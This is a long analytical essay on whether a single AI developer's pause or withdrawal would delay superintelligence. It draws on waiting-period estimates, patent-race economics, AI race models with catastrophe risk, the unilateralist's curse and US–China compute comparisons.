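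*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence itself. A 14-day wait before a company uses its newest AI model delayed it by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. Gould and Bostock consider this disappointing, since Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. During the wait, the company's researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. All these figures come from models built by one group, and Lifland warns that his estimates for waiting periods are medians of very wide ranges.

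The figure of two or three days also leaves out two things. Anthropic hoped that spending the six weeks on alignment and security might make the next model safer, even if it arrives at nearly the same time. And a commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from making models more capable to making them safe. That could slow the company more than the late start does.

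The other is imitation. If three competitors each delayed a training run because Anthropic had, the total effect would be larger than the estimate for one company's run. There is some reason to think they might. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, recounts that when Amodei called for a slower pace in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within the day. Agreeing required little of them, but by November OpenAI also had what Mowshowitz calls "somewhat embedded evaluators".

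### Whether a pause would ever end

Progress in AI depends heavily on outside funding. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *The AI trade is too big not to fail* (2026), more than $3.1 trillion had gone into American AI by September 2026, much of it borrowed against revenues that companies had not yet shown they could earn. If lenders lost confidence, every developer might slow down at once, and no one would be ready to continue at the old pace.

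*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) treats this as a reason to hurry. It argues that AI progress has only two basic drivers, Moore's law (the long-run improvement in computer chips) and rapid growth in investment, and that progress no longer looks exponential after adjusting for the increase in companies' spending. wolajacy thinks investors frighten easily, so a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter", when funding dries up and only Moore's law still drives progress. The post reverses the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book to "if no one builds it, everyone dies", and wolajacy thinks never developing superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate risk of extinction.

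This argument for building AI now denies that AI is inevitable. It contradicts the replacement argument if both are about the same decision, because "someone else will build it" and "otherwise nobody may ever build it" cannot both be true. But they can be true of different decisions. Someone might think that OpenAI would take Anthropic's place if Anthropic stopped, but that the money would never return if everyone stopped. That person would still have to accept that a general pause would delay AI enormously.

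Recent events support the claim that investors frighten easily. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that American developers use, lost its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI #196* that the market then dropped so much that Trump intervened to reinstate him. But Nvidia supplies nearly the whole industry, whereas a pause by one developer might only send its investors to a competitor.

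An AI winter would be much weaker evidence that superintelligence will never be built. If chips keep improving, the cost of building a given system keeps falling. Suppose that superintelligence would take $100 billion worth of computing today, and that the price of computing halves every two years. After twenty years the same computing would cost about $100 million, which thousands of companies could afford even if the markets had no enthusiasm for AI. Bostrom had this kind of route in mind, where general progress makes a neglected technology easy. Funding for AI also recovered after funders lost interest in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s.

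Grace doubts that people would forget about such a useful technology, and suspects that those who fear a permanent halt trust themselves far more than their successors. They act as if today's society were so much better at making decisions than any later one that huge sacrifices are justified to let it make the choice itself.

Later generations might also decide against superintelligence, as some rich countries have decided against nuclear power for decades. A technology's profitability depends partly on what the public will accept. But those countries had other ways to make electricity, and other countries kept building reactors. Grace seems right that a halt would probably end, but wolajacy has identified a problem with ending it on schedule. A company that plans to pause for three months and then resume assumes that its lenders will still fund it.

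### One company, one country, every country

In the earlier example, the invented companies Ash, Birch and Cedar would reach the brink of superintelligence in January, February and June. Suppose that all three are American and that the best Chinese developer, Dogwood, would get there in August, seven months after Ash. If nobody's pace depends on anyone else's, the date changes as follows:

| Who holds back | Who arrives first | Delay |
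|---|---|---|
| Birch | Ash, in January | None |
| Ash | Birch, in February | 1 month |
| Ash and Birch | Cedar, in June | 5 months |
| Ash, Birch and Cedar | Dogwood, in August | 7 months |
| All four | Nobody, while the halt lasts | As long as the halt lasts |

If each of the three American companies withdrew alone, the separate delays to superintelligence would add up to one month, but if all three withdrew together, the delay would be seven months. An employee at any of the three could therefore honestly accept the timing claim about her own company and still campaign for a law that binds all of them. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies did something close to this when they signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development.

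Seven months is probably too low for the United States as a whole, because Dogwood's pace depends on the others. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect an American slowdown to slow China too. The American models whose answers Chinese companies could use to train their own would be weaker, and the algorithms and models they could steal would be worse. This effect would fade if Chinese developers did more of their own research, but it is unlikely to be zero while they still learn so much from American models.

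Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose an industry-wide limit on the share of computing power that companies can spend on making AI more capable. In their illustration, a company cuts that share from 64% to 19% and uses most of the freed computing power to serve more customers. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the *intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves AI faster and faster, by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable.

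The AI Futures Project's figures therefore range from a few days for one company's late training run, to about a year for an industry-wide cap, to 2040 for an international agreement. The broader measures are also stricter, so these figures don't isolate the effect of breadth. A single company that gave up nearly all its research would lose far more than a few days of its own progress. But however strict it was, it would probably delay the world by only about as much as its lead, unless others relied on its work or copied its restraint.

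If every state takes part, the only "someone else" left is a secret project or a government that breaks its word. Defending the timing claim in this case requires believing that a hidden project could match the pace of today's companies, which spend huge sums openly and use large numbers of chips that governments can trace. Most people who say that AI is coming whatever governments do probably mean that governments will never agree, which is the no-agreement claim. Small gaps between models are not evidence for that claim.

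## How one more competitor changes everyone's speed

The table for Ash, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood gave each developer a fixed arrival date. But no developer knows when its research will succeed, and developers may speed up or slow down when a competitor joins or leaves. Since the 1970s, economists have studied both complications with models of *patent races*, in which several firms spend money on research and the first to succeed wins a prize.

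### Five developers, then four

In the simplest model, each developer has the same constant *hazard rate*, *h*, which is the chance per unit of time that it succeeds, given that nobody has succeeded yet. A hazard rate of 0.1 a year means roughly a 10% chance of success in the coming year. The chance that a developer has not succeeded after *t* years is e^(−*ht*). If *n* developers' chances are independent, the chance that none of them has succeeded is e^(−*nht*). Together they are as fast as a single developer with a hazard rate of *nh*, so the average wait for the first success is 1/(*nh*) years.

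Suppose that five developers each have a hazard rate of 0.1 a year. One of them leaves and the others carry on as before:

| | Five developers | Four developers |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 2 years | 2.5 years |
| Chance of success within 2 years | 63% | 55% |
| Chance of success within 10 years | 99.3% | 98.2% |
| Chance of success eventually | 100% | 100% |

In this model, someone is certain to succeed eventually whether or not the fifth developer takes part, so the eventual claim is true. The timing claim is false, because the fifth developer's participation brings success forward by six months on average. Even a developer that probably won't come first has an effect, since it might get lucky.

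If *n* developers each have a hazard rate of *h* per year, one departure adds 1/(*n*(*n* − 1)*h*) years to the average wait. At a hazard rate of 0.1, that is five years with two developers and about ten days with twenty. The delay also depends on who leaves. If one developer has a hazard rate of 0.3 and four others have 0.05 each, the average wait is two years. It rises by three years if the first developer leaves, but by less than three months if one of the others does.

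### What the others do when one leaves

The remaining four might not carry on as before. To work out what they would do, let a firm's hazard rate *h* depend on its spending, *x*. Its rivals' hazard rates add up to *a*, the prize is worth *V* on the day somebody wins it, and *r* is the interest rate. The chance that nobody has succeeded by time *t* is e^(−(*a* + *h*)*t*), and a prize won at that time is worth *V*e^(−*rt*) today. Multiplying these together with *h* and adding up over all future times gives the expected value of the prize to the firm:

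*Vh* / (*a* + *h* + *r*).

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, assumed that each firm pays for all its research at the start. Its expected profit is then *Vh*/(*a* + *h* + *r*) − *x*. The firm should spend more until the last dollar brings in only a dollar. If *h*′ is the increase in the hazard rate from one more dollar, this happens when

*Vh*′(*a* + *r*) / (*a* + *h* + *r*)² = 1.

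The left side is the return on the last dollar. One more rival increases *a*, which reduces this return whenever *a* + *r* is larger than *h*. This always holds for identical firms, since even one rival has a hazard rate of *h*. Each firm therefore spends less when it has more rivals, because it pays in full for a smaller chance of winning. When a rival leaves, the others spend more, but under a fairly mild condition they don't fully make up for the loss, so the first success comes later.

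A year later, Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, changed one assumption and reversed the result. Their firms pay *x* every year until somebody succeeds. Since a rival's success also ends the spending, the expected cost is *x*/(*a* + *h* + *r*), and the expected profit is (*Vh* − *x*)/(*a* + *h* + *r*), apart from any fixed cost of entering. Setting its derivative to zero gives

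(*a* + *r*)(*Vh*′ − 1) = *h* − *xh*′.

If *W* is a firm's expected profit from being in the race, the condition becomes *h*′(*V* − *W*) = 1. A firm that wins gets the prize but gives up its place in the race, so it gains *V* − *W*. More rivals make a place in the race worth less, so each firm gains more by winning now and spends more to do it. When a rival leaves, the remaining firms spend a little less.

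A worked case shows how much this matters. Let *h* be proportional to the square root of spending, so that going twice as fast costs four times as much, and let the interest rate be 5%. In each model, choose a prize that leads each of five firms to a hazard rate of 0.09. Their average wait is 2.22 years. With a square root, *h*′ is proportional to 1/*h*, so when the number of firms changes, each settles on a new *h* that keeps the following expression the same:

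- In Loury's model, *h*(*nh* + *r*)² / ((*n* − 1)*h* + *r*).
- In Lee and Wilde's model, *h* + *h*² / (2((*n* − 1)*h* + *r*)).

When one of the five firms leaves, the results are:

| | Each remaining firm's hazard rate | Average wait | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loury | 0.0973 | 2.57 years | 0.35 years |
| Unchanged effort | 0.0900 | 2.78 years | 0.56 years |
| Lee and Wilde | 0.0876 | 2.85 years | 0.63 years |

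The delay is therefore four to eight months, depending on how the others respond. For the timing claim to be exactly true, each of the remaining four would have to speed up by 25%, spending 56% more. Even in Loury's model, they speed up by only 8% and spend 17% more.

AI companies pay for data centres years ahead and for salaries and electricity as they go, so neither model fits them exactly. Loury's model seems better for predicting whether a company will build another data centre. Lee and Wilde's seems better for predicting how much effort the company will put into research once the data centre is running, because it can use the chips to serve customers instead.

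Neither result holds for every kind of race. Ryvkin and Drugov, in *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments*, found that the effect of more competitors depends on how luck is distributed. If extreme luck is common enough, total effort can fall as competitors join, because the winner of a large contest is probably whoever got extremely lucky, and working harder does little to improve a competitor's chances. If AI research were like that, one company's departure might increase the total effort of the rest.

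### When one developer is visibly ahead

No firm can be ahead in these models. Doraszelski (2003) calls them memoryless because what a firm has learned from past research makes no difference to its current efforts. In such a model, a company that has worked on AI for ten years has the same chance of succeeding tomorrow as one that started this morning with the same budget.

In the simplest model in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), a firm's hazard rate rises with the time it has spent on research. The prize is large enough for one firm to make a profit, but not for two firms that both stay until the end. They proved that if one firm starts earlier, the other drops out immediately, however small the head start.

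If the follower stayed in the race, it could still win by luck, but it could never become the favourite. The leader would be the first to reach the point where it could expect a profit even against a rival that never gave up, and from then on it would certainly stay. The follower would then have to leave or expect to lose money. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower leaves now to save its money.

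A follower has more reason to stay if it can overtake. In another of their models, research has two stages, and a follower that is lucky in the first can jump ahead. In a third, each firm sees what its rival has done only after a delay. Each period it can rest, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost. Suppose the prize is worth 100, one step costs 4 and two steps cost 20, and the leader is one step from the finish:

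- *The rival is level.* Both take two steps, because if both finish in the same period, the prize goes to whoever has gone further. Each expects half the prize, less 20.
- *The rival is one step behind.* If the leader were sure that its rival had given up, it would take the cheap single step, but the rival could then catch up by taking two. So both have to be unpredictable. The leader takes two steps 60% of the time, and the follower drops out 68% of the time.
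- *The rival is two steps behind.* It cannot catch up even by taking two steps, so it drops out.

The longer it takes firms to see a rival's progress, the further behind a follower can fall before it gives up. AI companies often keep their strongest models private for a while. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes such a lag in its model, which gives a follower some hope of getting ahead before the leader notices. Many companies have stayed in the AI race while well behind, which suggests either that they can hope to overtake the leader or that the market can support more than one company.

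In *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), followers need not drop out. In the main model, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987) found much the same in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, which models a two-stage race where both firms step up their efforts if the follower catches up. But Harris and Vickers (1985), using a model without this uncertainty in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival.

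This matters to a company that wants to enter a race to make it safer. Suppose a leader working alone has a hazard rate of 0.2, so the average wait is five years. A careful company enters just behind it with a hazard rate of 0.15. If the leader ignored the newcomer, the average wait would fall to 2.9 years. But if the leader responds by speeding up to 0.25, the wait falls to 2.5 years. The newcomer's entry has then halved the average time the world has to prepare, partly because the leader sped up.

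A company that entered far behind would put less pressure on the leader. But Amodei's race to the top works best when the careful company is close to the front, which is where these models predict it will hurry the others most. The leading American companies are already so close together that they may be pushing one another about as hard as they can. If so, one more entrant would add less pressure, but a withdrawal that left a clear leader could reduce the existing pressure considerably.

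### How real competitors respond

*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) reports a laboratory test of such races. The experiment paired people randomly and anonymously, and varied who started ahead and how far there was to go. On average, people invested most when they were level with their opponent, which is consistent with Harris and Vickers's 1987 model. This is useful evidence about how people react to a close contest, though the stakes were much smaller than in a contest between companies.

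Evidence from real industries is less clear. In *Racing to Invest?* (1994), Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson examined the research programmes of ten large drug companies and found only a weak relation between one company's spending and its rivals'. In a 1997 study of disk-drive makers, Josh Lerner found that firms trailing the leader were the most likely to improve their drives, whereas in Harris and Vickers's model the leader works hardest.

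If AI companies respond to one another as little as the drug companies do, the calculation that assumes each company's effort stays the same may be the best guess. But AI companies may respond more, because they release models every few months and customers can compare them the same day, while a drug company can work for years before its rivals know whether a programme has succeeded.

### Models of the AI race

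Several recent models add the possibility of catastrophe. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), identical companies compete during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human experts in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Going faster improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all of them.

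A company in this model accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the danger by enough. As the number of companies rises, each has more rivals that might take the prize and counts a smaller share of the danger as its own. It therefore demands a larger reduction in danger before it will wait, and it goes faster:

| Companies | Computing power spent on capabilities | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
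|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, and chose the strength of the competition so that three companies would spend half their computing power on capabilities. From these inputs, the model calculates how the speed changes with the number of companies.

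Luck plays no part in the timing here, so a company that leaves does not take away a separate chance of early success. Its exit affects the timing only through how the others respond. If one of three companies leaves, the other two take almost ten months longer, but if one of five leaves, the timing stays the same because the remaining four are still going as fast as they can.

The ten months depend heavily on one assumption, though. Gan keeps the total danger at any given speed the same however many companies there are. When one of three leaves, each of the others therefore becomes responsible for half the danger instead of a third, which gives it a new reason to be careful. If each company instead brings a fixed amount of danger, the reduction that two companies demand is about 7.5% a month, hardly less than the 8.3% for three. (The percentages measure the hazard of catastrophe added up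 over the whole period.)

Another of Gan's calculations suggests that the delay in that case would be closer to two months than ten. In this calculation, one of the three companies almost stops its capabilities research, and the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35% of their computing power. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, they finish after about 20 months instead of 18.

The delay is this short partly because computing power doubles every six months in the model, so a company that goes slowly at first has more of it available for the later stages. The same effect shortens the delay from a complete pause, because in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) a company restarts with more computing power than it had when it stopped, and partly catches up.

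*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines how far two competing companies will go before they stop, rather than how fast. Each company's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's, while the danger depends on whichever technology is more advanced. If each company can see immediately when the other stops, they go at least as far as a company with no rival would, and possibly further, but not past the point at which either would stop even if it believed its rival was about to stand still.

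*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result. If a catastrophe would hurt every company equally, and is equally likely whether or not a particular company goes first, then the potential harm doesn't affect that company's decision. Suppose the company would lose 1,000 points in a catastrophe, which has a 10% chance of happening either way. The company expects to lose 100 points from the catastrophe whether it races or waits, so only the prize affects its choice. It can then be rational for every company to race even though they all expect the race to leave them worse off.

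This is nearly the replacement argument in mathematical form, and like that argument, it fails if the company's own haste adds to the danger. In Gan's model haste does add to the danger, so a company has some reason to slow down on its own, though much less than if it had to count the harm to everyone else.

### Second prizes, copying, chips and newcomers

The classic patent race has one winner, whereas several AI companies sell their models to millions of customers at the same time. In Lee and Wilde's model, firms gain less by winning if the losers are rewarded too. If each loser in the worked case gets a fifth of the winner's prize, each of the five firms slows from 0.09 to about 0.075, and the average wait rises from 2.2 to 2.7 years. One firm's departure then delays success by 0.72 years instead of 0.63. The pattern is similar in Gan's model, where losing companies keep part of their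 value. If early arrival matters half as much for winning the prize, three companies take 29 months instead of 18.

The patent-race models surveyed in *The Timing of Innovation* (Reinganum, 1989) also leave out copying, because they assume that one firm's research does not help another's. AI companies clearly learn from one another. Suppose each of five developers gets a hazard rate of 0.08 from its own work and 0.005 from the work of each of the other four, for a total of 0.1. If one leaves, the others lose what they learned from it and fall to 0.095. The delay is then nearly eight months, instead of the six it would be if they stayed at 0.1.

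A follower's progress can depend on copying the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that starts six months behind and closes about 11% of the gap each month by learning from the leader. If the leader pauses, the follower has less left to copy as it catches up, so it takes about 12 months to overtake the leader, even though it started only six months behind. But a 12-month catch-up time is one of the model's inputs, so this result illustrates how copying works and isn't independent evidence of how long a leader could pause.

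Copying also makes it less rewarding to be first. Gan considers an extreme case in which every company publishes all its findings immediately. No company can get ahead, and each one's research moves everybody closer to the danger. The companies then choose the same slow pace as they would under a common rule in their joint interest, and take 69 months instead of 18. The result shows that copying can weaken the motive to race as well as help followers. It does not show that publishing today's research would slow AI down, because real publication comes late and leaves things out, and foreign rivals can read it too.

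If developers depend on the same suppliers, one developer's departure causes less delay. Suppose that five developers share a fixed supply of chips equally, and that a developer's speed is proportional to the square root of the number of chips it has. If one leaves and sells its chips equally to the other four, each has 25% more chips and becomes about 12% faster. The delay caused by the departure falls from six months to less than three. If speed were proportional to the number of chips, there would be no delay. Talented researchers who move to a competitor when their employer closes also reduce the delay. Gan gives each company its own computing power, which doesn't change when another company leaves, so the ten-month and two-month figures don't include this effect.

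The effect of a company's withdrawal therefore depends heavily on what happens to its chips and staff. If it shuts down and its competitors buy the chips and hire the staff, its exit may hardly delay them. A company that keeps both and moves them to alignment research and products, as Irving proposes, gives its competitors no additional resources.

Finally, a new firm might replace one that leaves. In one version of Loury's model, firms keep entering until none can expect a profit. If one leaves, the race becomes profitable again for a newcomer, which enters and restores the original expected date. The timing claim is then true, but only because an equally capable newcomer is ready to start immediately.

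Newcomers still appear in AI. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun launched in Paris in 2026 with €890 million. It is working on a different kind of model from the language models the leading companies sell, so it might be a poor substitute for one of those companies in the short run.

The delay depends heavily on how long a replacement takes to catch up. In the first example, one developer leaving a group of five delayed success by six months. If a new developer with the same hazard rate takes its place after one year, the average delay is only two months. If the replacement takes three years, the delay is about four months, because one of the others will probably have succeeded by then.

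## How many actors could build it, and the unilateralist's curse

A developer that stops will be replaced only if someone else is able and willing to build the same thing. People who make the replacement argument usually assume that there are many such actors, so one of them will go ahead whatever the rest decide. This inference has good mathematical support, but the philosophers who worked out the mathematics used it to argue that people should be more reluctant to act alone.

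### The most optimistic actor decides

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of people who all want what is best for everyone. Any of them can take a certain step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and its value is the same whoever takes it. Each person estimates that value and takes the step if the estimate is positive. Some estimates are too high and others too low, but a harmful step happens if even one person overestimates its value enough to think it beneficial. Such steps therefore happen more often than they should, which the paper calls the *unilateralist's curse*.

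One of their examples is Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits in 1859, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits and had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Let *V* be the true value of the step, which is negative if taking it would be a mistake. Each actor's estimate is *V* plus a random error, and *F*(*x*) is the chance that an error is no larger than *x*. An actor rightly holds back if its error is no larger than −*V*, which has a probability of *F*(−*V*). If there are *N* actors with independent errors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

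1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*.

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and the true value is one standard deviation below zero. A single actor holds back 84% of the time and goes ahead 16%. With five actors, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.84 to the fifth power, or 42%, so someone goes ahead 58% of the time. With twenty actors, someone goes ahead 97% of the time, even though each is as sensible and well-meaning as the single actor.

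Independent errors are an unrealistic assumption for AI companies, whose researchers read the same papers and often move from one company to another. If they tend to make the same mistakes, adding another company adds less risk. The actors can also share what they know before anyone acts. The table gives the chance that somebody takes the same bad step under different assumptions:

| | 1 actor | 3 actors | 5 actors | 20 actors |
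|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 16% | 40% | 58% | 97% |
| Errors with a correlation of 0.5 | 16% | 32% | 41% | 65% |
| Identical errors | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Independent errors, majority vote | 16% | 7% | 3% | Under 0.01% |
| Independent errors, decision by average estimate | 16% | 4% | 1% | Under 0.01% |

Voting and averaging work well here because independent errors tend to cancel out, but they would not help if everyone made the same error. A group therefore does best if its members think for themselves but decide together. Bostrom and colleagues suggest the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought".

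### A forecast and a piece of advice

The model supports the replacement argument as a forecast. If twenty companies could each take a dangerous step, and each decides for itself, at least one will probably take it even if nearly all think it's unwise.

But the model also gives each company a reason to distrust its own judgment, because a company that wants to go ahead when others do not is likely to be the one that has made the largest mistake. Bostrom and colleagues therefore propose a *principle of conformity*, which says that an actor that cares about the common good should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse if everyone in its position did the same. The more actors there are, the more reluctant each should be.

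Sometimes a higher standard of evidence is enough. Suppose the true values of possible steps vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and errors in estimating them are equally large. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of four actors should then go ahead only if its estimate is above 1, rather than 0. In the earlier example, where the true value is −1, this lowers the chance that someone takes the bad step from 50% to 9%. If the true value were 1, someone would still take the step 94% of the time.

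Actors can also follow existing laws, hold a vote, or each imagine how a vote would go. In 1974, American microbiologists suspended research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety.

The curse works in reverse when any one actor can block something good. If a treaty needs five governments to ratify it, and its true value is one standard deviation above zero, there is a 58% chance that at least one will mistakenly refuse. So governments should also be reluctant to veto a treaty alone. A company that pauses by itself has no such veto, because the others can carry on without it.

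There are reasonable objections to the principle. Bostrom and colleagues admit that it might have done more harm than good in the past, because much of what people now consider progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. A LessWrong post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, lists such mavericks, including Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman. It argues that where caution is needed, as with weapons technology, people already understand the possible harms. This is much less true of AI, since even the researchers disagree about whether it could kill everyone. Successful mavericks may also be easier to remember than failed ones.

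Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics of the curse but thinks societies often have the problem under control. A researcher who finds a promising drug should usually pass it on for further testing even if it might have side effects, because later tests exist to catch them. He thinks the curse matters most for unlikely disasters, weakly regulated activities and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three categories. Ten years later, AI developers still have fewer such tests to rely on than drug researchers do. Cain (2026), in *China has subverted the AI race*, reports that an American framework completed that summer gives the government 30 days to test new models before release, but only if the companies agree.

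### If someone else is certain to go ahead

The advice seems pointless to an actor who is sure that somebody else will take the step anyway. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, another LessWrong post, helps explain why. It starts from the fact that an actor's choice affects the outcome only if nobody else goes ahead, so the actor should ask what it would believe in that case.

Suppose a step is equally likely to be good or bad, and five actors each receive a private hint about which it is. Each hint is right 75% of the time, and each actor plans to take the step if their hint suggests it is good. You are one of the five, and your hint suggests it is good. If nobody else acts, the other four hints must have suggested it is bad, so the chance that the step is good is less than 4% and you should hold back.

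But the others can reason the same way. If they would hold back no matter what hints they got, you learn nothing from their inaction, and you should act after all. The stable solution is for everyone to act on a good hint only some of the time. With fifteen actors, each should act on a good hint about 15% of the time, which lowers the chance that someone takes a bad step from 99% to about 43%.

In this model, if another actor is certain to go ahead, your choice makes no difference, so you have no reason either to hold back or to go ahead. To justify going ahead, you have to drop the assumption that the step has the same value whoever takes it, and claim that you would do it better. This is the worse-builder claim, and a company can overestimate its own carefulness as easily as it can overestimate the value of AI. If five companies each compare themselves with the others, those that most overrate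 themselves are the most likely to enter the race in order to make it safer.

Few actors can be completely certain what others will do. Suppose there is a 90% chance that someone else will build a dangerous system if we don't. If they would, building it ourselves lowers the chance of catastrophe by *g* percentage points, because we are more careful. If they wouldn't, building it raises that chance by 20 points. Leaving aside AI's benefits, we should build it only if

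0.9 × *g* > 0.1 × 20,

so our extra care has to be worth more than 2.2 points. If we are 99% sure, 0.2 points is enough. The curse therefore matters less as we become more certain, but it never quite disappears. The 20 points should also reflect what we would believe if everyone else able to build the system had declined to, which would be a bad sign.

An actor can also be wrong about its rivals. Bostrom and colleagues describe the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realized in 1939 that splitting uranium might make an enormous explosion possible. He assumed other scientists were doing similar experiments, and at first resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding he had overestimated the German threat. If several people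 are each guessing whether a rival will build something, the one who most overestimates the threat will tend to move first and become the rival the others feared.

Sometimes an actor openly refuses to be bound by a group decision. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that could each cool the whole planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Four agree to hold a vote and respect the result. The fifth also wants a vote but will go ahead regardless. Bostrom and colleagues see a case for excluding it from the vote, since it would influence the others' decisions without giving up any freedom of its own. But exclusion does not stop it from acting, and the other four may need some way to restrain it.

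### Actors who want different things

The argument so far assumes that everyone wants the same outcome and disagrees only about how to reach it. But AI companies also want profits, and governments want power over their rivals. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes in a footnote two ways a self-interested actor can go wrong. An action might be good for the actor but bad for everyone else, or the actor might overestimate the benefit to itself.

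In the example with five actors, suppose that one would gain enough from the step to offset, in its own calculations, all of the harm. It then goes ahead half the time instead of 16%, and the chance that anyone does rises from 58% to 75%. Sharing information would make little difference to this actor, because it might know exactly how bad the step is for others and still want to take it. So when values differ, the forecast that someone will build is stronger, voluntary conformity is less useful, and enforceable rules are more useful.

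Differences in values also change what actors can learn from one another. When a company builds AI because it expects to make a fortune, its decision is poor evidence that building AI is good for the world. A decision to stop and give up the fortune would be much better evidence that something is wrong.

Who gets a vote also becomes more important. A vote among those able to build the technology leaves out everyone who considered building it, thought it a bad idea and never acquired the means. Bostrom and colleagues warn that this could tilt the result in favour of building. The heads of the leading AI companies are an extreme example. Most of them run companies that exist to build AI, so even a unanimous decision to continue would be weak evidence that the world should want them to. People who will be affected might reasonably expect a vote too.

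### Who could lead

Far more companies can follow in AI than can lead, where leading means building a more capable system than any that exists and following means building something similar once a leader has shown that it is possible. The number of actors therefore depends on which of these they need to be able to do.

The clearest obstacle to leading is the number of chips it takes. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) compared the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with one of the largest in China, which the chip designer Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. They estimated the Chinese site's power supply from satellite pictures of its cooling equipment, then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips it probably holds. They concluded that it has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or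 about 7% of Colossus 2's. The uncertainty is large, but the top of their range is still only about 12%. They identified just two other Chinese sites that probably match it.

Huawei's site cost about $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. At the same price per unit of computing, a site as large as Colossus 2 would cost around $90 billion, though a buyer with access to Nvidia's chips might pay less. A developer can also rent computing power instead of buying a data centre, and one training run does not occupy a whole site for its lifetime. Even so, very few companies or governments could compete on this scale. Money and chips aren't enough to lead, since SpaceX has the largest data centre but is not one of the three leading developers.

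A whole country can use many sites. America's total AI computing power is about nine times China's according to Parrack (2026) in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, and roughly seven times according to Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

The gap in new chips is even wider. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that Feith cites, estimates that Huawei will make only 1% to 2% as much as the United States in 2026. The estimates differ in what they count, but they all imply that China could not soon equip a developer comparable to the leading American ones without foreign chips, unless it concentrated a large part of its supply in one project.

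One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips fast enough to keep them from sitting idle. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. But the computing power Nvidia gets from each gigabyte will grow from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

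American policy could change this quickly. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that three million exported H200 chips would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. A government that allows such sales and then says that China will build advanced AI anyway has helped make that true.

### Who could follow

Many more companies can follow, including dozens in China. In May 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year. They didn't, but they have stayed close, and Wang puts their lag at six to nine months. Cain reports that when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, independent evaluators ranked it third on a leading index of ability, behind two American systems.

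Developers can evidently follow the leaders with much less hardware. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible. If Meituan's claim is true, American export controls cannot keep a company from following the leaders, though they might still keep it from taking the lead.

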